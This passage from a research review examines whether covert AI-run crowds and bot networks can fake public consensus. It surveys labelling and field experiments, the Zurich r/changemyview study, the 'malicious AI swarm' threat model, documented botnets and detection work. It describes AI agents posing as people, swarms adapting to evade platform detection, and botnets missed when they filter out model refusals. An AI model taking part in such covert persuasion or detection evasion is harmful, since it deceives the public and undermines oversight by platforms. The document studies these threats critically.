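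The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged identically worded arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. This needn't contradict Gallegos and colleagues, who measured how far readers' own support for a policy moved. A reader can rate an argument lower because of its author and still be swayed by it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) is consistent with this, since labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

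Gallegos and colleagues' messages used evidence and expert endorsement to discuss policies that few people feel strongly about, such as drug imports and geoengineering. A fact about drug prices is equally useful whoever writes it. The researchers expect that an AI label might matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals. For example, "I was raised in this faith and it saved my marriage" loses nearly all its force once the reader learns that the speaker has never been married.

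A label should also reduce the influence of a crowd more than that of a single message. Twenty comments under twenty names look like the views of twenty people who agree. A label revealing that they share one author removes that impression but leaves the arguments intact. Gallegos and colleagues showed each participant only one message, so there was no apparent consensus for the label to undermine. Their result is good evidence that labels won't stop an AI from arguing well, but it doesn't show that labels would be useless against a false majority.

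### Awards from people and bots

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to ordinary Reddit users, rather than studying people in a laboratory, where participants know they are being studied. Each award was a badge that appeared under a post or comment and cost the researchers a dollar. Some awards came from an account that looked like a person's and greeted the recipient with "Hi, Reddit stranger". Others came from an account that identified itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The experiment had nine conditions, including a control group that received nothing, and 2,442 cases.

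Recipients were more likely to reply privately to an apparent human than to a bot. They thanked apparent humans less often when the award came from a lottery. But none of the awards made people post more than the control group over the next twelve hours. Lottery awards from bots seemed to backfire, as recipients later wrote fewer, shorter and less positive contributions. When an apparent human praised a recipient's moral integrity, the recipient's later contributions received more votes.

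These few effects are fragile, because Oda and colleagues made many comparisons and didn't correct for them. They acknowledge that the benefit of moral praise disappears under stricter tests. The strongest sign of a backfire would also fail a standard correction, even one that counted only the eight comparisons with the control group. The experiment mainly shows that a small amount of approval from one stranger, real or artificial, does little to change what people write. The private replies, though, suggest that people feel they owe an apparent human more courtesy than a bot.

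Oda and colleagues had approval from an ethics board but not the consent of the people they studied, and they describe the fake human accounts as a mild form of deception. They decided against collecting more data, partly because the awards didn't appear to benefit anyone.

### The r/changemyview experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts on r/changemyview, a section of Reddit where users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, to post comments written by a language model without telling anyone. They contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April.

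*How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments that later became public. The median comment was 226 words long, and the accounts established their authority through identity as well as argument. The main objections concern consent. The researchers profiled users demographically and deceived them about who was speaking, on a forum where people explain their beliefs expecting another person to take them seriously. Asch also deceived his volunteers, but they had agreed to take part in an experiment, and he explained the deception to each of them the same day.

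The experiment provides little evidence about group consensus pressure. It used many accounts, but each tried separately to change the mind of a person who had asked for counterarguments. The researchers did not compare the effect of several accounts agreeing with each other to that of a single account making the same case. A user who changed their mind might have responded to the reasoning, to the invented life story behind it, or to both, all of which a single account can supply.

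The episode also shows how hard a proper test would be. A hidden crowd works only on people who don't know about it, so researchers can't tell participants about it in advance. Lu and colleagues probably chose the best compromise, in which volunteers agree to take part in a study, meet undisclosed bots on a closed platform, and learn afterwards which stories were true. However, these volunteers know they will leave the platform within the hour, and the other users can't reach them afterwards.

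### What others think and what one thinks oneself

*AI swarms could fake public consensus*, from City St George's, quotes Professor Baronchelli, who describes the new danger to democracy as a shift from persuading people to manipulating perceived social norms. A perceived norm is a person's idea of what others believe or approve of, and it can change while the person's own view stays the same. This may have happened in Weaver and colleagues' study, where students thought an opinion was more popular after one man had repeated it three times.

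Most of the experiments with hidden machines measured something between what participants thought the group believed and what they believed themselves. Chen and colleagues recorded which words people used, and Gaubert and colleagues asked for a statement that a group would accept. Lu and colleagues came closest to measuring private belief by asking participants to judge whether a story was true, but the comments were still on the screen when they answered. To separate the two, a researcher needs to ask "What do most people here think?" and "What do you think?" as different questions.

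A false norm can have effects without changing anyone's view, because people who believe they are outnumbered may keep quiet, like the vegetarians who didn't sign the petition. Suppose 60 of the 100 regular users of a town forum support a new bridge and 40 oppose it. An operator adds 40 fake opponents, so the visible count becomes 80 to 60 against. If 20 supporters then decide that arguing isn't worth the trouble, it becomes 80 to 40. When the forum's owner discovers the fake accounts and deletes them, users appear evenly split at 40 to 40, although none of the 100 has changed their mind.

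## Fake-account networks and bot communities in real use

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of AI-run crowds far larger than the 40 fake opponents on that town forum. Twenty-two researchers circulated the paper in 2025, and *Science* published it in January 2026. It defines a malicious AI swarm by five features. The swarm's agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

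The researchers warn most about synthetic consensus, which UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (2026) describes as an engineered illusion that everyone agrees. A swarm could post the same opinion in many separate communities, word it the way each community talks, and add likes to make it look popular. Someone who saw the opinion among both conservative hunters and left-wing students would probably take it for broad agreement, because those two groups seldom copy each other.

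Older botnets mostly repeated similar messages on rigid schedules, which made them detectable. Operations staffed by people produced more convincing messages but were slow and expensive. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to post at the volume of botnets with the variety of human writers, and to stay in a community long enough to change how its members talk.

The article is an expert warning and doesn't measure anyone's opinions. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional and say that platform design could reduce them. The illusion of consensus that Yousif and colleagues found in experiments supports part of their argument. The article's claim that citizens follow the norms of their peers more than evidence is harder to defend. The experiments on comment threads didn't separate the effect of peer norms from the effect of evidence, and the AI persuaders that did best against champion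 debaters also made the most factual claims.

### Networks that investigators have found

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found one of the first botnets known to write with a language model. They searched Twitter for a phrase typical of ChatGPT's refusals, which some bots had posted by mistake. Some of the accounts that had posted it kept linking to the same three websites, which led the researchers to 1,140 accounts they named fox8. These accounts used stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They also followed, replied to and reposted each other. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group that had posted the same phrase.

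A visitor to a fox8 account would have seen what looked like a person with friends. Yang and Menczer recorded what the accounts did, but not whether anyone believed them. Their search would also have missed any network that filtered out AI refusal messages before posting.

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm that used AI. Verkkouutiset's *USA kaatoi Moskovan trolliverkoston* reports that the whole network had thousands of accounts. Some had detailed profiles and produced the content, while others shared it to make it look credible.

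The newest campaigns automate more of the work. According to The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, which carries a September 2026 New York Times report, operators in Iran, China and Israel used AI agents to open fake accounts and fill them with political posts. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities. IRTAFAX's *Meta заблокувала іранську ШІ мережу акаунтів впливу на вибори у США* (2026) describes what appears to be the same network and reports limited engagement from real users. The accounts tagged journalists and politicians and wrote to public figures, but none of these approaches produced results.

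IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, ran one of the Israeli campaigns and calls it a safety experiment. The Israeli news site Ynet (2026) reports that the company bought about 10,000 accounts and activated about 1,000 of them, and that the AI model chose the subjects and wrote the posts. Some accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him, so together they could stir up an argument but couldn't put anyone under unanimous pressure. A co-founder said the accounts had limited success in engaging users, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026).

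Companies have also reported much larger networks but said little about their audiences. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* describes a network of about 200,000 accounts, about 200 of which posted against AI data centres in the United States. In October 2026, X suspended more than 13,000 accounts in three suspected operations tied to Iran, Russia and China. Khaama Press' *X Suspends More Than 13,000 Accounts* (2026) notes that X's statement did not establish that how people voted had changed.

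Meta has given more detail about an Iran-linked network aimed at Azerbaijan, which it removed in early 2026. *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report* (Novruz, 2026) gives the network's size and following, and the table lists them alongside those of the other networks.

| Network | Size | Reported audience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 | 1,140 accounts | 74 followers per account on average | Yang and Menczer |
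| Iran-linked, aimed at Azerbaijan | 727 accounts and 3 pages | About 34,000 followers on Instagram and 4,000 on Facebook | Novruz |
| Iranian, aimed at the United States | 31 Instagram profiles and 4 Facebook pages | About 79,400 followers on Instagram | IRTAFAX |
| IntelEye | About 1,000 active accounts | Limited engagement | Okaz |
| Suspected Chinese bot farm | About 200,000 accounts | No figures | TechRadar |

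Follower counts are a poor measure of consensus pressure. About 14 of each fox8 account's followers were in the botnet, and many of the other 60 may also have been bots. Even real followers may have been there only for the memes. The reports also contain little information about whether the accounts agreed with each other in front of the same person, which a hidden AI crowd would have to do to reproduce Asch's experiment.

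Several operators have faked authority as well as numbers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two that used invented journalists and a think tank, one of which also posted comments in bulk. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that offered a self-described "expert community". This is closer to Kelman's credible speaker than to a crowd, and it may be more effective, because one trusted expert can convince people who would ignore a dozen strangers.

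Many disinformation operations still do not use AI. Mako (2026) reports in *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move* that one in four of the foreign disinformation operations that the European Union's diplomatic service detected in 2025 involved AI tools. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which covers Africa, predicts that campaigns combining people and AI will be more likely than fully autonomous ones, because effective operations still depend on people with local connections.

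### How long a false crowd can last

A single exposure to a group's opinion soon loses its influence, so a fake crowd meant to change someone's convictions would probably have to operate undetected for months.

One fake-account network aimed at Azerbaijan lasted more than three years, although individual accounts may have come and gone. Minval Politika's *Meta удалила сотни связанных с Ираном аккаунтов, нацеленных на политическую дестабилизацию Азербайджана* (2026) quotes Meta's finding that the network had been active since 2022. The network's personas had families, schools and jobs, and some posed as members of the Azerbaijani diaspora in Moscow.

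Checking one post at a time is an unreliable way to catch such accounts. The best text detectors available to Yang and Menczer could not reliably tell the fox8 bots from people, but the pattern of links among the accounts was conspicuous. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, combines the two approaches by scoring each message with a detector and then looking for concentrations of suspicious messages by user, period and topic. The method recovered campaigns that Grimme had planted in real data. It also found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 American presidential election.

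This kind of detection works best on large campaigns, because they leave the most traces. Five accounts that befriended one person and wrote a few messages a day would leave very little to group together. Schroeder and colleagues also expect operators to adapt by imitating genuine grassroots movements, and they see detection more as a way to make attacks harder than as a way to prevent them.

The platforms' own figures are hard to interpret. De Wolfe, in *X suspends 800 million accounts in one year over manipulation attempts*, reports that an X executive told British MPs in March 2026 that he was quite confident the remaining accounts were authentic. That August, X announced that it had discovered the 200,000-account bot farm. Meta says its automatic systems removed most of IntelEye's accounts, so an AI-run crowd can also be short-lived.

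The law offers limited help. California and several other states require automated accounts to identify themselves, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). Complying would reveal that a simulated crowd is made up of AI accounts, so covert operators have good reason not to comply.

### Whether the networks change minds

DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that, as of October 2026, generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether those campaigns influence public opinion remains in question. Her examples include Iranian propagandists who had Claude draft the doctrine for their campaigns. This may make a propaganda office more productive without making its audience more receptive.

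The most thorough study of effects concerns a 2016 operation, before the age of chatbots, in which employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on social media. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before and during the election campaign and matched their answers with the posts in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

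Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their vote. They could rule out all but small relationships for 17 of 18 outcomes on issues and polarisation. They estimated the shift in the vote towards Trump at −0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.15 to 0.78.

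The average was 4 posts a day, but exposure was very uneven. One percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts, while the typical respondent saw no posts from them in a given week. The study's totals imply that about 15 people each had roughly 30,000 Russian posts in their feeds over about eight months, or more than 100 a day, though nobody knows how many they read. Exposure was also heaviest among strong Republicans, who had little room to move further towards Trump.

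A campaign may also succeed without changing what people believe. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes a study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invented stories about luxury purchases by the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Paid influencers introduced each story into communities inclined to believe it, and real users then spread it. The researchers Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill followed 11 of these stories on X by counting posts that mentioned Zelenskyy together with a word distinctive to the story. Hardly anyone had mentioned him alongside "Cartier" until a story claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars there.

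In the week after a story appeared, posts mentioning it made up about 8 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy on average. Linvill points out that policymakers may mistake such talk for public belief, which would be a false norm of the kind Baronchelli describes. But a keyword count includes people who repeat a story to mock or debunk it, so the 8 percent measures attention rather than agreement.

### One person at the centre of a crowd

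This evidence does not show how a fake crowd would affect a person it singled out. Suppose an operation targets one user in a thousand and moves her opinion by 50 points on a 100-point scale. The average opinion of all thousand users would then move by 0.05 points, which a survey like Eady and colleagues' could not detect.

Seeing the Russian posts also had little in common with being in a group. Most of the posts reached users through retweets by ordinary accounts they already followed, rather than from a set of new acquaintances who remembered them, answered their doubts and agreed with each other. Eady and colleagues add that their study was observational and covered only Twitter, so they can't rule out effects through other channels.

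OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a rare case of fake personas gathering around one person. Accounts linked to China posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants and encouraged an influencer to keep making content critical of the United States. OpenAI thought the tactic was new. The influencer already held this view, so the accounts were rewarding an opinion rather than trying to change it. Approval from apparent fans could still make a person express a view more often and more strongly. That would be normative influence, which doesn't require a false claim about the world.

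This kind of targeting requires information about people. Scaling Laws' *The GoLaxy Revelations* discusses documents that describe a Chinese "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points. But collecting data is much easier than using it to change people's convictions, and a plan for a system is not evidence that the system works.

### Simulated networks

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, used a simulation to study how bots affect the spiral of silence, the theory that people who feel outnumbered speak up less, which makes others who share their view feel outnumbered too. In a highly polarised network, bots making up 2 to 4 percent of participants could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their position in the network and how dense it was.

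The result is less alarming than it sounds, because two evenly matched sides would each prevail about half the time without any bots. If the two out of three cases are those in which the bots' side won, the bots raised that side's chances from about 50 to 67 percent. The model also tracks only the opinions people express, not what they privately believe.

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, simulated the spread of posts through a network based on about 10,000 real Twitter accounts. Every post has a quality and an appeal, and users choose what to share by its appeal, its popularity among the accounts they follow and how recent it is. Fake accounts post only content of zero quality. Truong and colleagues then compared three tactics:

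- **Infiltration**, or getting real users to follow fake accounts, did the most harm. When each user had a 10 percent chance of following any given fake account, the average quality of what users saw fell by more than half.
- **Flooding** the network, so that fake content had 32 times the exposure of real content, reduced quality by a little over 30 percent.
- **Deception**, or making every fake post irresistibly appealing, reduced it by about 30 percent.

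Combining all three lowered quality by 70 percent. The finding about infiltration fits what enclosed groups do, since Miss Lee also befriended people before converting them. But a 10 percent chance that a user follows a given fake account is a lot to assume. It would mean 1,000 followers among 10,000 users, while a typical fox8 account had 74 on all of Twitter.

The model simulates users' feeds but not their beliefs, so it can't show that anybody came to agree with what they saw. It also measures harm across the whole network. Fake accounts did less overall harm in the model when they concentrated on particular kinds of user than when they spread out as widely as possible, but this doesn't show that the targeted users were harmed less.

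Different modeling assumptions can lead to nearly opposite advice for a manipulator. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs built a model in which bots may spread falsehoods more successfully because they have little direct influence on people. A user whom a bot sways only slightly stays close enough to her friends' views to go on influencing them, whereas a fully converted user may lose that influence. Simulations alone can't settle which model is right, because that depends on how real people treat a friend whose opinions have started to change.

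### Crowds that people join on purpose

A few services openly offer a crowd of bots. SocialAI, an app the developer Michael Sayman released in 2024, gives each user a feed like X's in which every other account is a bot. Users choose the kinds of followers they want, such as supporters, sceptics or trolls, and each post gets dozens of replies within moments. Sayman presented the app as a place to feel heard and get feedback.

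Little public information exists about who uses bot communities, for how long, or whether users' opinions change. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with groups of openly identified AI agents, but participants spent a single session with agents that a researcher had chosen.

SocialAI lets the user choose the group, which reverses the usual arrangement. A user who picks only supporters gets unanimous agreement with whatever he already thinks, which resembles the response of a single sycophantic assistant. If he picks sceptics, he gets the dissent that Daytop Village worked hard to prevent. Because he can replace the whole crowd at will, its disapproval probably affects him less than a single housemate's would.

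### Contacts the networks don't control

These networks differ most from a high-demand group in encapsulation. Daytop kept outside voices away from its newcomers, whereas the fake accounts posted where other voices were already plentiful. The network aimed at Azerbaijan posted false comments on the BBC and Radio Liberty, directly below professional news reports. On average, respondents in Eady and colleagues' study had about 35 posts from news media and politicians in their feeds for every Russian one.

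An online crowd could come closer to surrounding someone with a single view by driving away people who disagree. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could harass journalists, academics and dissidents until they withdraw from public life, and that distrust of open platforms could push users into closed groups, though they add that private groups can also be safer and have better norms. Since even one dissenter makes it easier to resist a majority, harassing the last few critics on a forum into silence might produce more conformity there than adding thousands of supporters.

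A forum without critics covers only part of a person's life. Someone at home can still object, as the wife of Miss Lee's student did, unless the crowd also persuades the person to keep the subject secret.
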